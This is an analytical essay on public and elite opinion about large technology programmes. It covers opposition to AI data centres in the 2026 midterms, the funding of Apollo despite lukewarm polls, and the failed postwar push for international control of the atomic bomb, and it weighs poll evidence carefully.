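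Poll results differ on how many people oppose AI data centres. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans really don't want new AI data centers, poll suggests* cites a Gallup survey, released in May, in which 70% opposed them in their local area. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 30% of respondents to the spring survey took neither side, and having that option may explain much of the difference between the polls.

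The same article reports a poll by the research company Public First in 15 large countries. Only 26% of Americans backed building more AI data centres, the lowest share of any country polled, compared with about 30% in Britain, France and Germany, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. The question was about building in general, so reluctance to live next to a data centre is unlikely to fully explain the low support.

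### What officials did

Local governments acted first. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the November 2026 elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). State governments followed, including some that had courted the industry. In August, Texas introduced a pause, which Annenberg describes as a halt to permits for large data centres. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, instead describe a pause by Governor Greg Abbott on new power grid connections during an energy audit.

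Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" the year before. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had wanted him to go further and impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The timing of the pause suggests he was anticipating voters' reaction, although strain on the grid also gave him a practical reason.

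Wisconsin offers clearer evidence that politicians anticipate how voters will react. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that David Crowley, the Democrat who won the race for governor, initially opposed any moratorium on data centres. When his Republican opponent took a harder line against them, Crowley changed his position before voting began. He came out in favour of a moratorium and promised to abolish a sales tax exemption for the industry.

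### What the November 2026 midterms showed

Local ballot measures on data centers produced the clearest result. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 measures in ten states, while Slade and colleagues counted 47, of which 44 passed. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the only place to side with the industry was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

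Truthout counted 11 outright bans in Ohio and seven measures that added other rules. In Kansas, voters in one place approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Across all the measures, 77% of about 266,000 votes favoured restrictions, but this electorate was small and unusual. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. The result shows how effective local refusal can be, but we can't infer from it how the rest of the country would have voted.

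The effect on candidates is harder to judge. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. But voters could call several issues major, and data centres were not the most important one. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted for Republican candidates, so their opposition did not outweigh party loyalty.

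Ohio's Senate race is the most plausible case of opinion about data centres affecting an election. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45% in a state that Trump had carried three times. An internal Republican memo, quoted by Truthout, had described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The people who wrote it had good private polling, but they were also looking for something to blame if he lost.

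Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, cites a Newsweek analysis that found the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. This does not show that they lost because of that support. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so Republicans were losing for many reasons, and more of the industry's strongest supporters were probably Republicans. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had promised a national moratorium, but don't say how many made the same promise and lost. A better test would compare candidates from the same party in similar districts.

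Politicians may act on the simpler explanation anyway. The Republican memo predicted that if Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose positions KSL reports, 32 favoured stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Trump can still block federal restrictions, but states and towns control much of what a data centre needs. A government building its own laboratory to test dangerous AI systems would have to ask many of the same officials for land, water and electricity.

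## How Apollo was funded without steady majority support

Apollo put twelve American astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, at an official cost of $25.4 billion. Congress kept funding it even though, throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, examined the polls and found that the nationwide support people often remember is largely a myth.

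### When Apollo had a majority

Later accounts disagree about when most Americans supported the programme. Hsu (2011), in *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*, says that more than half favoured continuing human lunar exploration only in October 1965. Marginal Revolution's *American public opinion toward the space program* (2012) cites the journalist Alexis Madrigal's claim that support for funding Apollo rose above 50% only in the months around the first landing in July 1969.

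Launius's paper contains both exceptions because pollsters asked two different questions. October 1965 was the only time more than half of respondents favoured government spending to send astronauts to the Moon, and July 1969 was the only time a majority, 53%, said Apollo was worth the cost. Madrigal seems to have mixed the two questions. His dates for majority opposition, July 1967 and April 1970, match the polls on government spending, but his exception matches the polls on whether Apollo was worth the cost.

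The New Atlantis, an American magazine, calls the 1965 result a plurality rather than a majority. It appears to rely on a third question, in which the polling company Harris told people that the space programme could cost $4 billion a year, so its description doesn't contradict Launius.

Mentioning a price usually lowered support. In May 1961, the month President John F. Kennedy proposed the landing, Gallup asked about spending $40 billion, or about $225 per person, to send a man to the Moon, and 33% were in favour and 58% against (Gallup 2005). According to The New Atlantis, support for the space programme was about twice as high that month when the question left out the cost. In 1967 Harris asked about the $4 billion and, separately, about the landing itself. The table shows both results, taken from HuffPost, with other polls from the period.

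| Date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Spend $40 billion to send a man to the Moon? | 33% yes, 58% no | Gallup |
| 1964 | "Go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon? | 26% yes, 66% "not too important" | The New Atlantis |
| Summer 1965 | Raise or cut the space budget? | 16% raise, about 33% cut | Launius |
| October 1965 | Favour government spending to send astronauts to the Moon? | More than half in favour | Launius |
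| 1967 | Is the space programme worth $4 billion a year? | About 33% yes, 54% no | HuffPost |
| 1967 | Favour landing a man on the Moon? | 43% in favour, 46% against | HuffPost |
| Around the start of 1969 | Raise or cut the space budget? | 14% raise, 40% cut | Launius |
| July 1969 | Is Apollo worth the cost? | 53% yes | Launius |
| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% yes, 56% no | The New Atlantis |

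The questions differ too much for the rows to form a trend. For instance, the fall from 53% to 39% after the landing may partly reflect the price in the 1970 question. A later experiment shows how large this effect can be. In 2003, support for a new Moon programme was 22 points lower when the question included the words "spending billions of dollars", according to Edwards-Levy, in *Would you go to the moon?*

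Apollo rarely had majority support, but its opponents were not always a majority either. In 1967, 46% opposed a landing and 43% supported it. On the budget, about half of Americans in 1965, and slightly fewer by 1969, wanted neither an increase nor a cut. Launius writes elsewhere in the paper that about 80% have favoured the status quo since 1965, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Support was weakest when people compared space with other uses of the money. For each of several alternatives named in a 1965 Harris poll, between 51% and 58% of respondents thought the money should go there instead. Launius found that spaceflight was regularly among the top programmes people would cut, while most preferred spending on job training and on tackling pollution and poverty. At best, this looks like a grudging permissive consensus.

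### Selling spaceflight in the 1950s

Few Americans expected a Moon landing when the 1950s began. Edwards-Levy reports that when Gallup asked in 1949 whether "men in rockets" would reach the Moon within 50 years, 15% said yes, and about five years later 38% did. Between the two polls, the magazine *Collier's* published an illustrated series in which the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and other specialists presented space stations and a lunar expedition as practical engineering. In 1955 Walt Disney put von Braun on national television to explain how spaceflight would work.

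The political scientist Howard McCurdy argued in *Space and the American Imagination* (1997) that this advocacy prepared the country for a real space programme by making spaceflight look imminent and connecting it with the American frontier and fear of the Soviet Union. In Scientific American's *Apollo 8*, McCurdy says the general vision of human spaceflight, including winged spaceships and missions to Mars, was in place before anyone had flown in space.

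The Gallup results support part of this account. Many more people came to believe that a landing was possible, and the timing fits the *Collier's* series, although news of guided missiles could have had the same effect. But only a third of Americans were willing to spend $40 billion on a landing in 1961, even after years of articles and television programmes, and after Soviet successes had given them another reason to pay for it. The advocates probably had more influence on the engineers and officials who would later need a plan than on the public.

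Evidence about later films is no stronger. Launius notes that in 1995 the public began to prefer human missions to robotic ones, and that pollsters partly credited the film *Apollo 13*. An American space shuttle also docked with the Russian station *Mir* that summer, so the polls can't separate the film's effect from the docking's.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

Kennedy declined to fund NASA's plans for Apollo in March 1961. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, three and a half years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Within a week, a US-backed invasion of Cuba had failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

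In his reply to Kennedy, which The Black Vault reproduces, Johnson said that the Soviets could already launch a laboratory with several people aboard and had crash-landed a rocket on the Moon. He added that neither country had a rocket that could land a person there and bring him back, so the United States had time to catch up. Logsdon, in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, calls the decision primarily political but notes that NASA had been studying a lunar landing for some time and could tell Kennedy that one was feasible by 1967.

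The best evidence of Kennedy's motives is a tape of a White House meeting on 21 November 1962. NASA's head of human spaceflight wanted another $400 million for Apollo, and its administrator, James Webb, refused to take the money from other programmes. Kennedy told Webb that Apollo had to come first because only beating the Russians justified the expense, and added, "I am not that interested in space." He may have exaggerated to win the argument, but he had less reason to misrepresent his motives in private than in a speech.

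The public cared less about the race to the Moon than Kennedy did. In 1965, only 4% of people chose reaching the Moon before Russia as one of their top three priorities for the government, according to The New Atlantis. In 1967, a third thought it was important to get there first.

Rivalry did add some support, though. In the 1967 Harris poll, 54% said the space programme wasn't worth $4 billion a year, and 60% said they would oppose continuing it at its current rate if the Russians were not in space. The New Atlantis concludes that competition raised support only slightly. The true effect was probably larger, because the question about the Russians didn't mention the cost, and leaving it out should have made people more favourable.

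Kennedy wanted Apollo to impress other countries, and it seems to have done so. The United States Information Agency's *Report Prepared in Research Service, Office of Research and Assessment* compares surveys taken in several countries just before and just after the 1969 landing. American standing in science and space rose, but the second round of interviews ended less than three weeks after the landing, so the surveys can't show how long the gain lasted.

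### Why Congress kept paying

Congress approved the first increase in 1961 with little debate. The first serious resistance came in 1963, when Webb asked for $5.7 billion, a 54% increase in one year. After months of hearings and hostile articles, Congress cut $612 million from the request. NASA still received $5.1 billion, far more than the year before, and the House had approved its programme by six to one, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

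Contracts were one reason for this support. NASA spent most of its money outside the agency, and at the peak about 400,000 people worked on Apollo, most of them for companies and universities. Nextgov's *Moondoggle* (2012) describes the programme as "part jobs program, part science cash cow". California firms received the largest share of the money, but NASA also built or expanded major sites in Texas, Florida, Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget, represented Houston, where NASA put its new centre for human spaceflight.

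Contracts gave members of Congress a growing reason to protect Apollo once it was under way, but hardly any existed in May 1961, so they can't explain why it began. Kennedy's deadline of a landing before the end of the decade also helped, because after his assassination in November 1963 a vote to abandon the programme would have looked like breaking a dead president's promise. His successor, Johnson, had recommended the programme and defended it as president.

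Opponents of Apollo also tended to have less political influence. According to Jalopnik's *The Case Against The Apollo 11 Moon Mission*, the historian David Nye found that support was strongest among men, the educated and the wealthy, while opposition was strongest among African Americans, women, the poor and the least educated. If affluent Americans have more influence on policy, as Gilens and Page argued, then Apollo had more support among people with influence on Congress than the overall polls showed.

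A small, committed public may also have helped sustain Apollo's budgets, but this is a guess, because the evidence here dates from the 1980s and later. The political scientist Jon Miller estimated that in 1981 about 10% of American adults were both very interested in space and well informed about it. According to the National Space Society, they strongly supported the space programme and believed that citizens like them could influence policy. The National Research Council's *Pathways to Exploration* (2014) puts the group at 9% in 1985 and about 5% in later years. Even 5% is millions of people, and a legislator was more likely to hear from them than from the much larger number who vaguely thought space cost too much.

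### The case against Apollo

Apollo's critics included a former president, leading scientists and writers on both left and right. Dwight Eisenhower, who had set up NASA, thought that a race would be rushed and wasteful, and that existing weapons protected the country. According to Human Progress, he called anyone willing to spend $40 billion on a Moon race for prestige "nuts". In May 1963, Republican Senate staff asked in a published report whether other national needs should come first.

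Scientists objected that Apollo was a poor way to do science. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, opposed a crewed mission, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Moon Landing was Opposed by Majority of US* (2025). Philip Abelson, the editor of the journal *Science*, argued in April 1963 that robotic probes could collect more and better data for about 1% of the cost. Warren Weaver of the Sloan Foundation said that $30 billion could instead give every American teacher a 10% pay rise for ten years, build universities in 53 poorer countries, and train 50,000 scientists and engineers, with money left for much else.

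In *The Moon-Doggle* (1964), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the race to the Moon distracted Americans from problems at home and drew talent away from more useful research. He thought satellites and probes could provide most of the practical and scientific benefits of space. A year later, the conservative writers Phyllis Schlafly and Chester Ward also attacked the planned Moon landing, though they thought liberals like Etzioni were endangering the country's defences, as The Space Review recounts. The civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. saw a "striking absurdity" in spending billions on an uninhabited Moon and a fraction of that on crowded slums, according to *Public Opinion About Space Exploration*.

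Abelson was right that science alone could not justify Apollo's cost, but he was too optimistic about robots. Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, whereas three Soviet robotic missions in the 1970s returned about 300 grams. NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, conceded that science was not the only reason for Apollo. Critics who showed that Apollo was an inefficient way to do science had therefore not answered Kennedy's argument about prestige.

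Weaver and King made a stronger argument, because the money had other uses whatever Apollo was for. But it was politically weak, since Congress would not necessarily have spent the savings from cancelling a Moon landing on teachers or slums. Apollo's critics could agree that it was a mistake, but not on an alternative that might win a majority in Congress. Eisenhower worried about taxes, Etzioni wanted attention to problems at home, and Schlafly and Ward wanted stronger defences.

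### The offer of a joint mission

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy told the United Nations General Assembly that the first flight to the Moon need not be a national competition, and suggested exploring a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. The two countries had just signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A shared mission might have improved relations further and reduced the cost of Apollo, which Congress was starting to question.

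Many in Congress disliked the idea. Thomas wrote to Kennedy the next day to ask whether he still wanted a strong American programme. Kennedy replied that the country needed one either way, to compete or to cooperate from a position of strength. On 10 October the House voted by 125 to 110 to ban spending on a landing with any communist country. The final law instead barred NASA from paying for a joint landing with any other country unless Congress consented.

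The Soviet government never formally accepted the offer. On 12 November Kennedy told Webb to prepare proposals for cooperation, but was killed ten days later. It is therefore impossible to know whether he could have persuaded Congress.

The offer weakened the argument that had secured Apollo's funding. Legislators who had voted to beat the Soviet Union had little reason to pay for a partnership with it, and those who already thought the programme too expensive could ask why it still needed a deadline. Public opinion seems to have had little influence on the vote. HuffPost reports that Americans supported joint missions in most polls from the 1970s onwards, but by then the United States had already won the race. An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975.

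### A budget that peaked before the landing

NASA's budget stopped growing several years before Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. It was $5.1 billion in 1964 and $5.3 billion in 1965, according to Scientific American. By Hsu's figures, NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.3% in 1965. An inflation-adjusted measure of the budget puts its peak in 1966. By the 1969 budget year, Congress was providing about $4 billion.

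Part of this decline was normal for a construction project. Engineers had designed the rockets and builders had finished most of the launch sites by the mid-1960s, so NASA needed less money. But Congress was also paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and it chose not to fund much of what might have followed Apollo. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

Americans began to lose interest in space before they won the race to the Moon, not afterwards, as some people say. In late 1968, when Apollo 8 carried astronauts around the Moon, about 30% of Americans wanted the government to do more in space and about as many wanted it to do less. By the landing the following July, about 20% wanted more and about 40% wanted less, according to the figures in *Apollo 8*.

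### Approval in hindsight

More Americans came to think the space programme was worth its cost in the decades after the Apollo spending ended. Pollsters repeatedly asked whether the programme had brought enough benefits to justify its costs. In 1979, ten years after the first Moon landing, 41% said yes. The figure was 47% in 1994 and 55% in 1999, Gallup reports, and it reached 58% in 2009 and 64% in 2019. Support was higher when CBS News and the *New York Times* asked the narrower question of whether the effort to land people on the Moon had been worth it. In their polls, 47% said yes in 1979 and 66% in 1994, and CBS found 71% in 2009.

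Gallup's *Majority of Americans Say Space Program Costs Justified* shows that in 2009, 63% of younger adults thought the benefits justified the costs, compared with 54% of people aged 50 and over. Nostalgia among people who had watched the landing therefore doesn't explain the rise. The younger group had never paid for Apollo or seen it compete for money with the Vietnam War and the fight against poverty, and they knew it had succeeded. In the first series, people were judging the whole space programme, including the satellites they used every day.

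A politician who wants to start a programme like Apollo can't rely on these figures, because they show that voters may come to accept the cost of a successful programme decades later, long after the officials who needed their support have retired.

The return to the Moon has become popular too, though support falls when cost is mentioned. NASA's Artemis programme sent astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Edwards-Levy reports that in an Ipsos poll just after the launch, 62% of Americans said the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs and 34% disagreed, with almost no difference between the parties. NASA had an 80% favourability rating.

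The Ipsos question mentioned costs but gave no amount. In a 2019 CBS poll, 71% favoured sending astronauts back to the Moon. When the same poll asked about spending an extra $1.6 billion to get there by 2024, CBS News reports that 45% called it a good use of money and 52% would have spent it on something else. Today's supporters are also approving a much smaller burden than Apollo's, since NASA now receives less than 1% of federal spending.

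### Watching for asteroids

Apollo's purpose was prestige, but NASA also does *planetary defence*, which means looking for asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth and studying how to deflect them. In 2023 the Pew Research Center repeated its 2018 question about NASA's priorities, and asteroid monitoring again ranked far above sending people to the Moon or Mars.

| Activity | Top priority, 2018 | Top priority, 2023 |
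|---|---|---|
| Monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth | 62% | 60% |
| Monitoring the Earth's climate | 63% | 50% |
| Sending astronauts to the Moon | 13% | 12% |
| Sending astronauts to Mars | 18% | 11% |

Other pollsters have also found a preference for protection. In a 2021 Morning Consult survey reported by The New Atlantis, 62% called asteroid monitoring an important or top priority, while about a third said the same of sending people to the Moon or Mars.

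Polls showing support for asteroid monitoring are poor evidence that people would support an AI inspectorate as readily. Pew's respondents could call every activity a top priority, and monitoring asteroids requires nothing of them. The telescopes are cheap, don't restrict anyone's business and don't require trust in a rival country. Almost nobody benefits from leaving a dangerous asteroid undiscovered.

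High approval has not secured the money either. Missed deadlines are better evidence of neglect than planetary defence's tiny share of NASA's budget, which Dreier pointed out, since even a fully funded telescope costs far less than a Moon rocket. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids and comets at least 140 metres across by 2020, but did not provide enough money, and NASA had found fewer than half by then. In 2022 NASA proposed delaying the space telescope designed to finish the search by at least two years, so it could spend the money on other missions. Few voters would have noticed the delay. The Artemis Moon rocket was also late and far over budget, but it had contractors in more than 40 states, and Congress kept funding it.

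## Public and elite opinion on international control of the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, unlike Apollo, shows that a government can take a large programme a long way when almost nobody outside it has an opinion about it. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, officials, scientists and voters had to decide whether the United States should try to keep its monopoly on the bomb or put the bomb under international control, with shared rules and inspection.

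### Secrecy until August 1945

The US Army's engineers took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, and the War Department hid most of its cost in broad budgets for engineering and war production. By early 1944 the sums had grown too large to hide from everyone in Congress. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders that February and several senators a few months later, and these legislators got the funding approved without a debate. Stimson had already persuaded Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, not to investigate the project's plants. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

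The atomic bomb project was secret, so voters could not object to it, but officials expected to answer to them later. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Days after Hiroshima the government published a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, backed the publication partly to justify the spending, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021). Their paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studies the period for lessons about technologies such as AI.

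The scientists who built the bomb had little means of pressing their opinions about its use. In July 1945 the project's Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists about how to use the bomb. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance for the Japanese to surrender before the bomb's full use. Other scientists petitioned Truman not to drop the bomb without warning. The petitions never reached him, according to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report based on the project's files.

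Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. In a *Fortune* magazine poll released in November 1945, 54% said the United States had been right to use the two bombs on cities as it did, and another 23% wished it had quickly dropped many more. Fewer than 5% would have used none. Respondents were judging a weapon that had worked in a war that was over, so the poll can't show whether they would have agreed to pay for it in 1942.

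### The polls on secrecy and control

*The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) compiled the American surveys released in the last three months of 1945. The table gives four results from Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), with the pollsters' key phrases in quotation marks. The remaining respondents had no opinion.

| Poll and release date | Choices offered | Share choosing each |
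|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 27 October | Put "the secret of making atomic bombs" under the UN Security Council; the United States should "keep this secret to itself" | 17%; 71% |
| Gallup, 27 October | The United States can keep the secret; "other nations will develop atomic bombs" | 22%; 65% |
| NORC, 24 November | For defence, rely more on "our own ability to make better atomic bombs"; on the world organisation's ability to prevent "any country, including our own" from using them | 43%; 48% |
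| NORC, 1 December | A world police force has atomic bombs and countries may develop their own; a UN law bans making them, with "a world-wide FBI or detective system" to enforce it | 31%; 54% |

The first result looks like a rejection of international control and the last like an endorsement of it. Zaidi and Dafoe cite another poll from October, in which 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs as weapons. If 71% wanted to keep the secret, at least 38% must have wanted both, though this figure is rough because it combines two polls.

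Some of this overlap comes from how the questions were worded. Gallup asked people about handing something valuable to a council on which the Soviet Union had a seat. In its question about detectives, NORC assumed that the United Nations would try to stop the use of atomic bombs and asked only which method would work best. The 54% who chose detectives therefore preferred inspection to an armed world police force, but not necessarily to an American monopoly.

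People could also want a monopoly now and international control later without contradicting themselves. Truman took this position in a radio address on 9 August 1945, saying that the United States and Britain would not reveal the secret until they had found a way to control the bomb. Gallup's question offered no answer for people who agreed with him, so they would presumably have chosen to keep the secret. His speech may also have been an elite cue, since it came weeks before Gallup first asked the question in September.

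The word "secret" was misleading. Many people imagined a single piece of information that would let any country make a bomb, so they could easily think that sharing it would immediately give Moscow one. Scientists replied that the basic physics was already public, and that a rival would mainly need factories, uranium and engineers.

In the summer of 1946, researchers sponsored by the Social Science Research Council interviewed people across the United States at length about the reasons for their views. Eberhart (1947) reported the results, and the research also led to a book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948). By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, but a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in general terms such as working for peace. The interviewers asked only the better informed whether the United Nations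 should control the bomb. These respondents were overwhelmingly opposed, and most thought the proposal meant giving the secret of the bomb to foreign countries.

Yet in a Gallup poll that month, 54% wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that could control every country's armed forces, including America's, and only 24% were against. Eberhart's interviews help explain the contrast. People sincerely supported international cooperation in principle, but when they considered a specific proposal, they thought of immediate American interests. Most distrusted the Soviet Union. They also believed that an American monopoly on the bomb kept everyone safe, because the United States would never start a war, and very few considered how the monopoly might look to the Soviet Union.

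Even people who knew that the American monopoly would end often did not connect this with the question of control. Most opponents of UN control had just told the interviewer that other countries could soon make a bomb. Half of all respondents were not worried about the bomb at all. Only about one in seven of these gave a reassuring fact about the bomb, such as the American monopoly, as the reason. Most said that they couldn't do anything about it, were too busy, or left it to the government. The bomb had been a low priority for the public from the start. When Gallup asked in October 1945 about the country's most important problem for the coming year, 42% named jobs and 2% named controlling the bomb.

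Later polls suggest that Americans became more attached to the weapon as relations with Moscow worsened, though the questions changed too much to measure a trend. By October 1947 about 60% thought that the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, though it did not do so until several years later. In August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test, Gallup reported that 70% opposed a pledge not to use the bomb first and 20% supported one.

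### Scientists, officials and Congress

The atomic scientists thought secrecy would fail. They argued that other countries would have the bomb within a few years, that there was no defence against it, and that an arms race would leave everyone less safe. An article in the University of Chicago Magazine, written about three months after Hiroshima, challenged the assumption that "secrecy means security". About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby and give interviews. They had prestige and newspapers wanted to hear from them, but George Kennan, a diplomat who met some of them in 1946, thought them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

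Scientists did not all agree. In October 1945, a digest by the Soviet news agency TASS relayed the chemist Irving Langmuir's warning that if the Soviet Union got the bomb and the United States stopped improving its own, Moscow would rather destroy America than negotiate.

Truman's advisers disagreed too, and some changed their minds. In late 1944 Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he considered that hopeless and proposed a direct bargain: the Soviets would not develop a bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. The Secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal, objected that the bomb was "the property of the American people", and that the administration could not give it away without being sure they agreed. Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, hoped at first that the American monopoly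 would make the Soviets more cooperative. When it didn't, he took a plan for international control in stages to Moscow in December.

Military leaders wanted atomic bombs to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the only choices were a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" or exclusive supremacy for the United States and its allies. He usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to make a bomb, and outsiders could hardly contradict him because he had more secret information than anyone else. Secrecy also misled the armed forces. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would have 196 bombs for a war, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

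In Congress, the debate over international control became tied to the question of who should run atomic energy at home. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have given the armed forces a large role. Many scientists opposed it and supported a bill by Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, a story Groves may have leaked. Support for military control rose, and Truman, who had backed McMahon, became less willing to insist on a purely civilian body.

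Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August. It created the civilian commission that the scientists had wanted, with a military liaison committee. But it also imposed secrecy that they had opposed, by barring the government from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country, even Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

### From the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the Baruch Plan

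In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to design an American proposal. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, led its consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas. They concluded that inspectors alone could not keep the world safe, because power stations and bomb programmes need many of the same materials, and a government could build up a legal industry and then divert its output to bombs.

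The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess what its owner intended. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed would be hard to turn into explosives. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed.

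Under the plan published as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs at the end, but the plan set no date for it to stop making them. The first disclosures would cover only what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work.

Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him "quite sick". Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and made several changes. On 14 June 1946, he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a very different plan five days later.

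| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns mines and runs all dangerous work | The authority runs dangerous plants and licenses or inspects the rest, including private mines | No international ownership |
| Violations | Early warning and cooperation, with no automatic penalty | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
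| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished on atomic matters | Kept |
| First step | Limited disclosure of information | A survey of uranium and other resources, including Soviet ones | A ban on making and using bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme depended on Soviet-American cooperation. Baruch responded to this dependence with a threat of force, but the order of steps in his plan was probably a bigger obstacle than the punishments. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch wanted it to play both before the United States gave up anything important. If the Americans then withdrew, they would still have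 their bombs and would know much more about Soviet resources.

Most of the public argument was about the veto, which mattered less than other issues. As Wallace and other critics pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it outside the Security Council, whatever the voting rules were. In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a rejection.

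### Did public opinion decide the outcome?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the public had a powerful influence on the debate, although elite opinion mattered most. They also conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, each of which was probably sufficient on its own. Their evidence shows that opinion affected whether the United States negotiated, whom it sent and what it said, but gives little reason to think that different public opinion would have led to an agreement.

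Domestic pressure led Truman to commit the country to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Congress pushed the other way. When Byrnes left key passages about proceeding in stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, senators feared that he would share information before any safeguards existed, and he had to restore the passages. Truman then chose Baruch largely to satisfy Congress, which gave Baruch the power to harden the plan. Baruch worried about even small shifts in public support, and he had presented ending the veto as so important that he could hardly compromise on it later.

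Officials responded to their own impression of public opinion, which was cruder than what the polls had found. Time's *International Heads Up* described Americans as "stridently against" any real surrender of their lead in making bombs. The 71% in Gallup's poll supports this description, but NORC's poll does not, as it found a near-even split between those who favoured American bombs and those who favoured the world organisation. The president might have found more support if he had explained control as a way to inspect Soviet plants rather than as giving away a secret, though nobody can know how long that support would have survived the spy scandal.

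The Soviet Union would probably have rejected even a more generous American offer. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet soil. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American". This was reasonable, since the United States and its allies had most of the votes at the United Nations. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A recollection that late is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what the Soviet government did at the time. Historians still know much less about the Soviet side than about the American one.

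American leaders were also unwilling to give up much. Truman had lost interest in a deal by mid-1946, and Baruch preferred no agreement to one with weaker terms. Many officials expected the American atomic monopoly to last for years, so they saw little harm in waiting. Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published in 1972, calls the plan an early, serious attempt at control, while some later writers consider it propaganda. Both governments used the talks to make the other look responsible for the arms race.

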